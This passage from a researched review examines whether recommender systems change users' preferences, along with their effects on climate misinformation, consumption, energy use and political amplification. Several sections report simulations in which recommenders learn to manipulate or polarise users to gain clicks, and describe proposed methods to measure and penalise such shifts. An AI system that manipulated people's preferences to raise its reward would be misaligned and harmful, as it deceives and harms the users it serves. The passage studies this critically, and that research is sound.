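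zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, quoted the passage on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked whether anyone had evidence for it. Russell wrote that the way to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. This goes further than the feedback loop behind Pariser's filter bubble, which can make a feed one-sided while the user's tastes stay the same.

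In Pomeroy's *The promises and perils of AI*, a World Economic Forum podcast from January 2022, Russell called this a by-product and did not accuse the companies of planning it. A recommender has no concept of a person, he said, only a history of what it showed and whether somebody clicked. It learns from many such histories which choices bring the most clicks in the long run.

The argument has five steps, and they are not equally well supported.

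| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| The system maximises clicks over a long period | True of some systems, but Stray and colleagues describe most as ranking by immediate response |
| What people see changes what they want | Plausible, but nobody knows the size of the effect on a real platform |
| More predictable people click more | Follows if the system can work out what they will click on |
| People with extreme views are more predictable | An assumption, with some evidence against it |
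| The system discovers this and makes use of it | Shown in simulations |

Because a recommender chooses what to show, it can get more clicks from a predictable user, unless that user predictably ignores everything. Suppose one reader clicks on half of all left-wing articles and half of all right-wing ones. The system gets 50 clicks from 100 recommendations whatever it shows. Another reader clicks on 80 per cent of left-wing articles and 20 per cent of right-wing ones. This reader is no keener on news overall, but the system gets 80 clicks from 100 recommendations if it shows only left-wing articles.

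The news experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues gives little support to the idea that extreme views make people more predictable. People with extreme views had a weaker preference than centrists for articles matching their own position, but were more willing to like or share what they had read. A system that counts likes and shares could therefore gain from a more extreme audience even if that audience were harder to predict.

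### A two-step example

An invented example shows how looking ahead can change a recommender's choice. The recommender makes two recommendations to one user. If it starts with a moderate video, the user clicks with probability 0.5 and does not change afterwards. If it starts with an extreme video, the user clicks with probability 0.4, but seeing the video raises the probability of the next click to 0.8.

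| First video | First click | Second click | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Extreme | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A system that counts only the first step shows the moderate video, because 0.5 is higher than 0.4, while a system that adds up both steps shows the extreme one, because 1.2 is higher than 1.0. Replacing clicks with satisfaction ratings would not change the result.

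Systems that look ahead usually give later rewards less weight. If γ (the Greek letter gamma) is the weight on the second click, the extreme video wins when

0.4 + 0.8γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ

which means when γ is above one third. The result also depends on how easily people change. If the user has to click on the extreme video to be affected by it, the average probability of a second click is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62. The total falls to 1.02, and the extreme video wins only if γ is above 0.83. A lasting change has the opposite effect. Over ten recommendations, a user who changes at the start and stays changed produces 7.6 expected clicks, compared with 5 from a user who never changes.

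The example also shows why extreme recommendations are poor evidence of such a strategy. If people clicked on the extreme video with probability 0.6, a system that could not look ahead would show it too. Someone replying to zdgroff proposed this simpler explanation: people click on extreme political content, so a system that maximises clicks supplies it, and they may become more extreme as a result. The harm could be the same, but the remedy would differ. Making the system more short-sighted would remove an incentive to change people, but the system could still show them whatever they click on now.

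### Why short-sighted systems may not be safe

Most recommenders rank items by people's immediate responses, which might seem to prevent them from learning the strategy that Russell described. Some systems do take later responses into account. A 2018 YouTube system credited a video with rewards from the following hours, and Facebook has experimented with reinforcement learning to adjust its notifications. A system can also end up acting as if it looked ahead even when its designers built it not to.

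Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed how a recommender can learn to change its users. A recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions or by changing its audience until their clicks are easier to predict. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is a change in a system's incoming data that the system itself causes. The system has an incentive to cause such a shift whenever the shift would improve its performance. The incentive is "hidden" if the system would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training, and "revealed" if it would.

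Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The system played each round against its own previous move. Betraying added half a point to its score in the current round but took a full point off its score in the next. A system that always cooperated would average 0 points per round, and one that always betrayed would average −0.5. The researchers designed their systems to consider only the current round, so the systems should have betrayed every time, and with ordinary training they almost always did.

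The researchers then added population-based training, a common technique in which many versions of a system learn side by side. At regular intervals, copies of the best fifth replace the worst fifth. With large populations, the systems often learned to cooperate. Each version still considered only the current round, but selection revealed the hidden incentive because versions that happened to cooperate scored better and were more likely to be copied.

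Designing a system to ignore the future is harder than it sounds. One common learning method failed to ignore it even without selection. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. A system that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so its records link cooperation with high rewards.

Krueger and colleagues also built a small simulated news service. Showing an article always increased the reader's interest in similar ones, and readers who disliked the top article came back less often. Selection among 20 recommenders made predictions more accurate, but it also made readers' interests change faster and by larger amounts. The audience changed faster too, and usually shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. The extra change appeared only when recommenders were right more than 60 per cent of the time, and selection reduced change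 when they were less accurate.

Companies also select among versions of their recommenders. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) describes this process as a powerful form of optimisation involving thousands of engineers. Suppose a company tests two short-sighted recommenders that differ only in how often they happen to show extreme videos. If people respond as in the two-step example, the version that shows more of them gets more clicks over the whole test. The company keeps that version, although its engineers never considered changing anyone's preferences and the recommender's calculations did not account for such changes.

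The comparison with population-based training is imperfect, because a company compares far fewer versions and a two-week test cannot favour a change whose benefits appear only after six months. The risk should grow as companies run longer tests and judge them by long-term measures, which they might do for good reasons, such as discouraging clickbait.

The researchers proposed repeatedly moving each version to a different copy of the environment, so that the benefit of any change it caused went to another version. A platform might do this by regularly reassigning users between the recommenders in a test. This remedy greatly reduced the problem in the simple games but did not work well in the simulated news service.

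### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied systems that take future clicks into account. They began with two imaginary students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the pictures. The system has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Her interest affects which articles she will click on, and the articles the system shows her may change that interest.

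They call user tampering "learnable" if the system can influence a user's preferences and would gain reward by doing so. To say when a system actually "exploits" it, they compare two policies, meaning rules for what to recommend in each situation. Let π be the policy that the system learned, and π′ the one that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. The system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation s,

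π(s) ≠ π′(s)

This definition gives a precise meaning to a charge that otherwise seems to assume that the machine has intentions. But it does not distinguish good influence from bad, so it also covers a system that shows someone beginners' chess videos because that person will later enjoy advanced ones.

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the system made 30 recommendations to each of five kinds of user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. It used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each choice. A "strong left" user, for example, at first clicked on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that showing people articles from the opposing side makes them more partisan, as Bail and colleagues had reported in 2018. They capped the chance of a click at 75 per cent.

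With left-wing users, the recommender learned a strategy in three phases. For about the first quarter of the recommendations, it showed left-wing and centrist articles to identify the kind of user. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on but which made them more left-wing. In the second half it showed left-wing articles, which got the clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists what they already liked, because nothing it showed them had any useful effect.

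A rough calculation shows how the middle phase can increase total clicks. A strong-left user who never changed would be expected to click on 12 of 30 left-wing articles. Suppose instead that the system shows seven left-wing articles, then eight right-wing ones, and that these raise the chance of a click on a left-wing article to the maximum. Fifteen more left-wing articles then bring the expected total to 2.8 + 0.8 + 11.25, or nearly 15 clicks.

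The simulated system also used this strategy on types of user that were not in its training. However, a much simpler system performed about as well by recommending the first ten articles at random and then keeping to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans found it worrying that training repeatedly led to the manipulative strategy when a safer one worked about as well. The same result suggests that a platform might lose little by avoiding the strategy.

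They acknowledge that the simulation was far simpler than any real platform and gives little evidence of how tampering would appear on one. They also assumed how users would respond to opposing views, and without that assumption the middle phase would have gained nothing. Sparr's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), extended the idea to deliberate manipulation by rewarding simulated recommenders for polarising or depolarising people. Sparr presents this as a possible future use and does not try to prove that anyone is doing it.

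### Measuring and limiting preference shifts

A company could try to predict how a recommender would change its users before releasing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this. Engineers train a model on past records of what people saw and chose, and the model estimates the preferences behind those choices and how they changed. Engineers can then simulate how the same people's preferences would change with a new recommender.

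They also need to decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues named some "safe shifts" that they were willing to trust, rather than trying to define harmful ones, and treated large departures from the safe shifts as suspect. One safe option was for preferences to stay as they were at the start. Another was for them to change as they would if the recommendations were random, a rough substitute for having no recommender.

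To measure a departure, they take the items that people chose under a recommender and value them under those people's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had after random recommendations. If the items have a high value only under current preferences, the recommender has probably changed those people.

The simulated users started with similar preferences and drifted towards preferences they expected the recommender to satisfy. The researchers deliberately made users with certain preferences choose less randomly, so that a system could gain engagement by shifting everyone towards those preferences. The table gives the total value of the items chosen over each run, on an arbitrary scale.

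| Recommender | By users' current preferences | By their initial preferences | By preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Looks ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Looking ahead raised engagement by 31 per cent, but the items people chose had slightly negative value when judged by their original preferences. A platform that tracked only engagement would have counted this as a success. The short-sighted system shifted people's preferences in the same direction, though less far, which is further evidence that short-sightedness does not fully prevent a recommender from changing its users.

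The third recommender also looked ahead, but its training gave equal weight to all three measures, so it did well on the two that the others were not trained on. Its engagement was about 30 per cent lower than that of the system that looked ahead without a penalty, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. Compared with the short-sighted system, which is closer to what most platforms use, the loss was only about 8 per cent.

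A real company could not observe preferences directly, so the researchers repeated the training with preferences estimated from 7,500 records of past use. The penalty worked almost as well as before, although the estimates made the manipulative system look better than it was. The method also assumes that engineers know roughly how people choose between items, and the simulation left out the beliefs about the world that real preferences depend on.

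### When a change of preference is welcome

People often want their preferences to change. Someone may come to love opera because a friend kept playing it, or change their mind about a policy after hearing a good argument. Krueger and colleagues therefore distinguish between giving a system no incentive to change people and giving it an incentive to keep them the same. They generally prefer giving it no incentive, because people can then still change in response to good arguments or evidence.

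A recommender rewarded according to a user's original preferences would fail to adapt when those preferences changed naturally. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics independently of the system. The system would still recommend very little about politics because its model of that person was out of date. They see no easy way to separate natural changes from those the system caused.

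Random recommendations are not a neutral standard either. If most of the videos on a platform come from one political side, so will most of a random selection. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, random recommendations also produced extreme interests, though slowly.

Russell has proposed asking what people think about the way their preferences change. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), he calls such views "meta-preferences". A person might be happy for a course of lectures to change their politics but object if a feed did so to increase their viewing time. This standard is sensible, but it only works if people know how a recommender is influencing them, and a person who has already changed may approve of the result.

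Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, raises the related problem of whether a machine should serve a person as they are now, as they will be years later, or some average of the two. He also points out that culture and propaganda have long shaped people's preferences to suit those in power. A recommender could add to this a separate strategy for each person, constantly adjusted to how they respond.

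### A simulated society

A recommender can also change how people treat one another. Carvalho simulated a network of people who either cooperated or cheated in a prisoner's dilemma with their contacts and tended to copy contacts who were doing well. People could look for a replacement for a contact who cheated, and a recommender suggested whom to choose. Carvalho counted these replacements as engagement.

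People with honest contacts had no reason to look for others, so a recommender that suggested cheats got more use than one that suggested cooperators. Carvalho trained some recommenders to maximise engagement, measured by replacements, and others to maximise the final number of cooperators. In networks of 10, 100 and 500 people, the recommenders that maximised engagement left few cooperators, but in a network of 30, the best of them left about half the population cooperating, which was high compared with simpler methods of recommendation.

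Carvalho also let people in a network of 1,000 switch recommenders. At the start, 10 per cent used a recommender that suggested cooperators, and the rest used one that suggested people at random, which stood in for an engagement maximiser. By the end, about 56 per cent used the recommender that suggested cooperators. Nearly half of the population cooperated by then, compared with 6 per cent when everyone used the random recommender.

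This supports the idea that competition could help, but the simulated users could see which users were doing well and copy their choice of recommender. On a real platform, someone who leaves may lose contact with friends, and a recommender may harm people who don't use it. Carvalho also suggests that a recommender trained under competition might learn to treat people well until it dominated and then exploit them, a strategy the recommenders in these experiments had no opportunity to learn.

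### Evidence from systems in use

Neither this work nor the audits of YouTube show that a deployed recommender has learned to change people's preferences in order to increase engagement. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. Russell's position is weaker than the passage in his book suggests. On the podcast that Pomeroy hosted, he said that the evidence was suggestive but "not conclusive", and that his claim about what the systems had learned came from mathematical models. He also said that the records that could settle the matter belong to the companies.

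More recent technical descriptions also leave open whether a recommender can learn to change its users. Google's engineers train YouTube's PLUM system to predict clicks and do not directly reward it for changing viewers, but selection between versions of the system could still favour those that change viewers.

zdgroff doubts that current systems do what Russell claims, because changing people is hard and the benefit would be small compared with random variation and with the clicks available from showing people what they already like. Arithmetic supports part of this objection. Showing the extreme video in the two-step example costs 0.1 expected clicks at once. If the effect lasted for 1,000 later recommendations, it would need to raise the chance of each click by only 0.0001 to repay the cost. But to estimate a click rate of about 0.5 with a standard error of 0.0001 takes 25 million recommendations.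 A large platform has enough data, though its system would also have to separate the effect of one kind of video from everything else the person saw.

The audits provide some evidence that recommenders don't steadily push users towards extremes. When Hosseinmardi and colleagues' bots followed YouTube's recommendations, they saw milder videos than the partisans whose histories they had copied. But such an audit could miss other strategies. Kasirzadeh and Evans's system made left-wing users more partisan by showing them right-wing articles, and an auditor might have mistaken that mix of articles for a healthy variety of views.

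A better test would offer the recommender a choice like the one in the two-step example. One of the replies to zdgroff suggested giving it one item that people are likely to click on and another that gets fewer clicks but makes those who click more polarised. A system that repeatedly chose the less popular item would be giving up clicks now for some later gain. Researchers would then have to check that the gain came from changed preferences, because an extreme video might just introduce people to a channel they had always been likely to enjoy.

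zdgroff proposed checking for changed preferences with an experiment. One group would use a recommender and another would not, and then both would use the same service. If the first group's choices had become easier to predict, the recommender had probably changed them, although it might have done so by giving them new information. Russell's claims about fascism and democracy would be much harder to test in this way. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials are poorly suited to society-wide outcomes such as polarisation, which emerge from the ways people influence one another.

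## Climate misinformation, consumption and energy use

A recommender can harm the environment without changing anyone's tastes. It may spread false claims about the climate, encourage people to buy polluting products, or keep them streaming, which uses electricity. A score based on the viewer's satisfaction does not measure these effects.

The effect of recommender systems on climate beliefs is the hardest to trace. For a recommender to mislead people about climate, misleading videos have to exist, the recommender has to show them to people who would not have found them anyway, and watching them has to change minds. Most studies of climate videos on YouTube cover only one or two of these conditions.

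### What searches and suggestions led to

*Science and Environmental Communication on YouTube* (Allgaier, 2019) examined the first 20 search results for each of ten terms. Allgaier collected most of the results in 2015 and searched through Tor, a network that hides a user's identity and location, to avoid personalised results.

More than half of the 200 videos opposed the scientific consensus, but the proportion depended on the search term. Only 9 of the 80 videos found with "climate", "climate change", "climate science" and "global warming" challenged it, compared with 97 of the 120 found with the other six terms. One of the six was "chemtrails", the name of a conspiracy theory that aircraft secretly spray people with toxic substances, so believers' videos were to be expected. But scientists use "geoengineering" to mean deliberately altering the climate to counteract warming, and someone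 who searched for that word after hearing it on the news would also have found mostly chemtrail videos.

For *Why is YouTube Broadcasting Climate Misinformation to Millions?* (2020), the campaign group Avaaz studied YouTube's recommendations in August 2019, seven months after the company announced that it would recommend fewer borderline videos. Researchers ran three searches and used YouTube's data service to collect videos related to the top results. They then watched and fact-checked the 100 related videos that came up most often for each search.

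| Search term | Misinformation as a share of the 100 videos | Its share of their views |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming | 16% | Over 20% |
| Climate change | 8% | 17% |
| Climate manipulation | 21% | 27% |

In the "climate change" list, misinformation videos averaged about 2.4 times as many views as the others. Their popularity may have been either a cause or a result of YouTube recommending them.

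The evidence does not fully support Avaaz's conclusion that YouTube was showing misinformation to millions of people who would not otherwise have seen it. The misinformation videos had 21.1 million views in total, but this includes views from searches, subscriptions and links on other sites. The data service also only approximates the suggestions that viewers see. As a check, the researchers searched YouTube in private browsing windows in December 2019 and found several of the same videos among the suggestions, so YouTube was recommending at least some of them. This fits what Faddoul and colleagues found about climate-hoax videos.

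YouTube replied that it downplayed borderline videos, favoured authoritative sources and displayed information boxes on subjects such as climate change, according to The Express Tribune's *YouTube promoting climate denial videos* (2020). It also told *TIME* that it had not designed its recommender to demote videos "based on specific perspectives", according to The Business Standard's *YouTube 'actively promoting' videos spreading climate denialism*. YouTube was already demoting flat-earth videos, so it may have regarded some climate denial as opinion rather than misinformation. Avaaz found information boxes on 64 per cent of the misinformation videos it analysed, but they were a weak remedy because they gave general facts about global warming without warning viewers that the video was misleading.

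An audit of TikTok found that the platform recommended hardly any climate videos. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, set up eight American accounts with an interest in climate change. Each account searched for climate videos, then watched, liked and bookmarked 25 of them. Four accounts chose videos calling for climate action, and four chose videos that disputed climate change or opposed climate policies. The accounts then scrolled through TikTok's For You page for about an hour a day over 15 days, watching any climate video that matched their position and any cooking video.

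TikTok showed the eight accounts only 6 climate videos in total, and cooking came to dominate their feeds. It showed 5,117 political videos to eight similar accounts with an interest in American politics. This is evidence that TikTok was not steering people interested in the climate towards denial in September 2025. But the accounts were new, and their interest in cooking gave TikTok something popular to show them instead. TikTok also showed them almost no accurate climate videos, so a feed can leave people uninformed about the climate even if it doesn't show them misinformation.

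### From denying warming to attacking solutions

The content of climate denial has changed since Avaaz's study. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, measured the change for its report *The New Climate Denial* (2024). It collected transcripts of 12,058 climate-related videos, posted between January 2018 and September 2023 by 96 channels known to have published climate denial. It then divided the transcripts into one-minute passages and used an AI model to classify the claims.

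"Old denial" is the claim that the planet is not warming or that humans are not the cause. "New denial" is the claim that warming is harmless or beneficial, that solutions won't work, or that climate scientists and campaigners are unreliable. New denial rose from 35 per cent of these channels' denialist claims in 2018 to 70 per cent in 2023.

The percentages do not show that old denial became less common, because the total number of claims also grew. If a group of channels made 100 claims in 2018 and 250 in 2023, old denial could fall from 65 to 30 per cent of the total while rising from 65 claims to 75. Two researchers both agreed with the model's label for 78 per cent of a sample of passages, but they could see the label before they decided.

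The category is also broad enough to include claims that a climate policy is flawed or that people need nuclear power, which are open to legitimate debate. CCDH acknowledges that the model cannot check whether a claim is true. The study is therefore better evidence of a change in what the claims are about than of the amount of misinformation.

In *Mapping Emerging Climate Misinformation Playbooks in the Global South*, Locatelli, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a similar change in Brazil without limiting their study to channels known for denial. They used a language model to classify 226,775 YouTube videos about the climate from 2019 to 2025. Between 2019 and 2024, old-denial videos fell from 753 to 426 and new-denial videos rose from 546 to 709. The combined total fell from 1,299 to 1,135, a small part of a collection that averages about 32,000 videos a year. In a test, the model's classifications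 matched human judgements for 77 per cent of videos when it had to distinguish the two kinds of denial.

After the 2024 floods in the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul, old-denial videos attributed the rain to natural changes in the climate. New-denial videos accepted that humans were warming the planet but blamed the floods entirely on other causes. A viewer who trusts climate science would probably reject the first argument more readily than the second.

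New-denial videos also attracted more views. The most popular tenth averaged more than 150,000, compared with roughly 50,000 to 100,000 for old denial. This could be because YouTube recommended them more, but Locatelli and colleagues did not collect data on recommendations. News outlets, which may have larger audiences, had also begun to publish new denial.

None of these studies measured people's beliefs before and after they watched the videos. CCDH cites its own polling, in which 43 per cent of adults and 56 per cent of teenagers who were highly active on social media agreed that humans are not the main cause of rising temperatures. But people who already doubt the science may seek out videos that support their views. To measure the recommender's effect, researchers would need to randomly assign people to feeds with and without such videos and compare their beliefs some weeks later.

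### Google's rule on advertising

Advertising can encourage people to make more climate denial videos, even if the recommender does not favour those videos. YouTube pays creators 55 per cent of the revenue from advertisements on their videos and keeps the rest. Avaaz found advertisements from 108 brands on the most viewed misinformation videos in its study. The advertisers included Greenpeace and WWF, which said they had not known their advertisements were running on these videos.

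In October 2021 Google announced that it would stop placing advertisements on content that contradicts the scientific consensus on the existence and causes of climate change. Google's *Updating our ads and monetization policies on climate change* (2021) lists calling climate change a hoax and denying that greenhouse gases contribute to it as examples. Google still allowed advertisements on debates about climate policy and discussions of the varying effects of climate change. The rule therefore covers old denial but leaves out most new denial. Extending it to all new denial would also penalise people with reasonable objections to particular policies.

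Enforcement was inconsistent from the start. In an early check, the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback found advertisements on 17 of 36 videos that its reviewers had judged to contain climate misinformation. In 2023 CCDH and a coalition of campaign groups identified 200 misleading climate videos that had carried advertisements. According to CCDH's *YouTube's Climate Denial Dollars*, half of them directly broke Google's rule. Because the sample included only videos that had carried advertisements, it does not show how often YouTube enforces the rule.

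The most recent test, Science Feedback's *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation*, appeared in October 2026. Science Feedback and the Spanish fact-checkers Maldita.es reported to YouTube 163 French- and Spanish-language videos that were earning money in breach of the rule. YouTube answered none of the reports. After 72 hours, fewer than 5 per cent of the videos showed signs of having lost their advertisements, though YouTube may have acted on others later. The test also left out any videos that had lost their advertisements before the researchers searched, so it measures YouTube's response to reports rather than its overall enforcement.

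The sums are probably small for YouTube. CCDH estimated in 2024 that the company could be making up to $13.4 million a year from the 96 channels in its study. This assumes that every view earned advertising revenue at $4 per thousand views, the top of CCDH's range, and it includes videos unrelated to the climate. At $0.25, the bottom of the range, the total would be about $0.8 million. If YouTube kept 45 per cent, its share would be between about $0.4 million and $6 million.

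Goodrow's argument that borderline videos cost YouTube advertising revenue did not apply to the 163 videos, which were all earning money when the fact-checkers reported them. Removing their advertisements would not have changed the recommender's objective. Science Feedback notes that YouTube's only rule against climate misinformation is the one that removes advertisements, so a video without them can stay online. YouTube can still recommend that video unless it also classifies it as borderline.

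### What people buy

Online shops also use recommender systems, and each extra product they sell has to be made and delivered. A shop can easily count the purchases that follow a click on a recommendation, but not all of these are extra, because many of the shoppers would have bought something similar anyway.

Suppose that 1,000 shoppers who see recommendations buy 120 jackets, 80 of them after clicking on a suggestion. Another 1,000 similar shoppers who see no recommendations buy 105. The recommendations added 15 jackets, although the shop attributes 80 to them. If each jacket causes 20 kilograms of emissions, the extra purchases add 300 kilograms.

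Recommendations can also change which jackets people buy. If they led shoppers to second-hand or longer-lasting ones, and average emissions fell to 17 kilograms per jacket, the 120 jackets would cause 2,040 kilograms of emissions, less than the 2,100 kilograms from the 105 jackets bought without recommendations. Recommendations for cheap jackets that wear out quickly could increase emissions.

Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation, based on Amazon purchases, measured the variety of what people bought, but not how much they bought or the environmental effects. For Netflix, Zielnicki and colleagues estimated that replacing personalised recommendations with a simple list of popular titles would reduce viewing by 12 per cent. This suggests that personalised recommendations can increase total consumption, at least on a service where each extra film costs the subscriber nothing.

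### Electricity for recommending and streaming

Streaming uses electricity in data centres, in networks and on viewers' devices. *Evaluating Sustainable Interaction Design of Digital Services* (Preist and colleagues, 2019) estimated that YouTube caused greenhouse gas emissions of about 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Many people play music videos without watching them, and the paper estimated that sending these listeners only the sound would save about 300,000 tonnes a year, or 3 per cent of the total. The listeners would lose nothing, so their clicks, watch time and survey answers would not have revealed the waste.

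Developing recommenders uses electricity too. *From Clicks to Carbon* (Vente et al., 2024) reproduced typical experiments from recommender research and estimated that those for an average deep learning paper caused about 3.3 tonnes of emissions, 42 times as much as those for a paper using traditional methods. These estimates cover academic research and cannot be scaled up to a commercial platform.

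Neither estimate describes YouTube in 2026. The 2019 figure predates Shorts, and both predate PLUM, the system YouTube adapted from a large language model. Recommenders built on such models can need much more computation than older ones, but more efficient chips and cleaner electricity can offset some of the added emissions.

Recommendations cause only part of streaming's footprint. If electricity use rose in proportion to viewing, the 12 per cent difference at Netflix would mean that personalisation accounts for about 12 per cent of the electricity used to stream its films and series. The true share is probably lower, because network equipment uses much of its power even when few people are watching. The net effect also depends on what people would otherwise do. An evening of videos may replace an evening of television, which uses a similar amount of electricity, or a long drive, which uses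 far more energy.

Viewers pay for the electricity their devices use, and platforms pay for the electricity their data centres use, so both have some reason to save it. Neither has to pay for the climate damage, which is an externality, unless a carbon tax or similar charge adds its cost to the price. Greater efficiency may not reduce that damage if the recommender also increases viewing. If a platform used 20 per cent less electricity per hour of video but people watched 30 per cent more, its total electricity use would rise by 4 per cent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Emissions would rise by the same proportion unless the electricity became cleaner, even if viewers were fully satisfied with every extra hour.

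## What engagement ranking amplifies, in findings from 2021 to 2026

Anger shows up in a platform's records of its users as comments, replies and shares, while carbon emissions don't show up at all. A score based on engagement counts these responses as signs of interest, so furious and grateful replies both lead the system to predict that people will respond to similar posts. If replies carry a large weight, the ranking will favour posts that people argue with.

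### Points for reactions at Facebook and X

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions". The *Wall Street Journal* revealed in September 2021 how many points the new ranking gave each kind of interaction, using internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a substantial comment 30. The ranking also adjusted these points according to how the people involved were connected. Facebook's own researchers warned that the change was having unhealthy effects on political content and news.

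The *Washington Post* reported in October 2021, from the same documents, that Facebook began counting the angry-face emoji as five likes in 2017. Facebook reduced this to four in 2018 and to zero in September 2020. The company's data scientists found that people then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. By that point, the extra weight seems to have been doing harm without increasing engagement.

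Twitter published its recommendation algorithm's weights in 2023. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply, so a reply counted 27 times as much as a like.

Suppose that the system is choosing between two posts for one user. It predicts a 10 per cent chance that the user will like post A and a 0.2 per cent chance of a reply. For post B, which is more provocative, it predicts a 2 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply. Counting only likes and replies, the scores are

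A: 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.002 = 0.077

B: 0.5 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.145

Post B ranks higher, although the user is five times as likely to like post A. The ranking would be the same if every predicted reply to post B were an insult.

B beats A whenever a reply counts more than ten times as much as a like, because A's lead in likes (8 percentage points) is ten times B's lead in replies (0.8 points). X's weights have since been on both sides of that ratio. X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's analysis of that code, gives 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. The reply weight rises to 20 for original posts when the user and the poster follow each other. By early December X had raised the weight on a like to 0.708, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread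 by Mick, an X user who reads each release.

| Weights | Like | Reply | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 0.077 | 0.145 | B |
| August 2026 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.060 | 0.060 | Tie |
| August 2026, mutual followers | 0.5 | 20 | 0.090 | 0.210 | B |
| December 2026 | 0.708 | 5 | 0.081 | 0.064 | A |

The last row assumes that X had left the ordinary reply weight at 5. The scores also leave out dozens of other predictions, including negative ones. For example, a predicted "not interested" click would lower the score of a post that annoys people, and X changed the weight on that prediction from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December.

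As *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, rare reactions need larger weights to affect the score at all. But the 2023 weights did much more than offset rarity. If 7 of every 100 reactions are replies and the rest are likes, replies supply about 67 per cent of the points under the 2023 weights and 43 per cent under the August 2026 weights.

Published weights can show what a system rewards, but not which posts benefit, because that depends on predictions made from data about users' behaviour. The Knight Institute argues that this data matters much more than the code, because different algorithms trained on the same data tend to behave alike. Researchers therefore have to compare feeds to find out what the ranking promotes.

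### Political reach on Twitter

Amplification is the extra exposure that ranking gives an item compared with a stated baseline, usually a chronological feed. Twitter was able to measure it because, when it introduced a ranked home timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1 per cent of users on the old one. In a study led by Twitter's own researchers, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared these users with a sample of people who had the ranked version. They defined amplification as

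(share of ranked users reached ÷ share of chronological users reached) − 1

If a party's tweets reach 30 per cent of ranked users and 20 per cent of chronological ones, its amplification is 50 per cent.

The researchers studied tweets from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of every major party. In six of the countries, it helped the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one, while in Germany there was no significant difference. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking increased the Conservatives' reach by 167 per cent and the Liberals' by 43 per cent. In Britain, the increases were 176 per cent for the Conservatives and 112 per cent for Labour.

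When Huszár and colleagues compared individual politicians, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. For example, two parties might have two politicians each. On the chronological feed, every politician reaches 10 people, with no overlap within a party, and ranking doubles each politician's audience to 20. If the first party's politicians still reach different people, the party's total audience grows from 20 to 40. If the second party's politicians now reach the same 20 people, its total stays at 20. Amplification is then 100 per cent for every politician and for the first party, but zero for the second party.

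Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less from ranking than moderate parties in the same country. In American news, tweets linking to partisan outlets gained more than those linking to centrist ones, with a slight advantage for the right, but this pattern changed with a different set of ratings for the outlets' politics.

The experiment probably understates the effect of ranking, because people with chronological feeds still saw what people with ranked feeds chose to share. It also doesn't explain why the right benefited. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation, using feeds from February 2023, after Elon Musk had bought Twitter. Right-leaning accounts again gained more from ranking than left-leaning ones, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how agitating an account's posts were,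 whether Musk had replied to or reposted it, and its verification status.

A ranking can therefore favour one political side without measuring anyone's politics, if that side's accounts do more of what the ranking rewards. The study is correlational. Musk's influence cannot explain the results from 2020, but it was large in 2023. In a politically balanced sample of 376 people that year, his account appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 ranked ones. The chronological feeds were more politically segregated than the ranked ones, which fits other evidence that people narrow their own feeds by choosing whom to follow.

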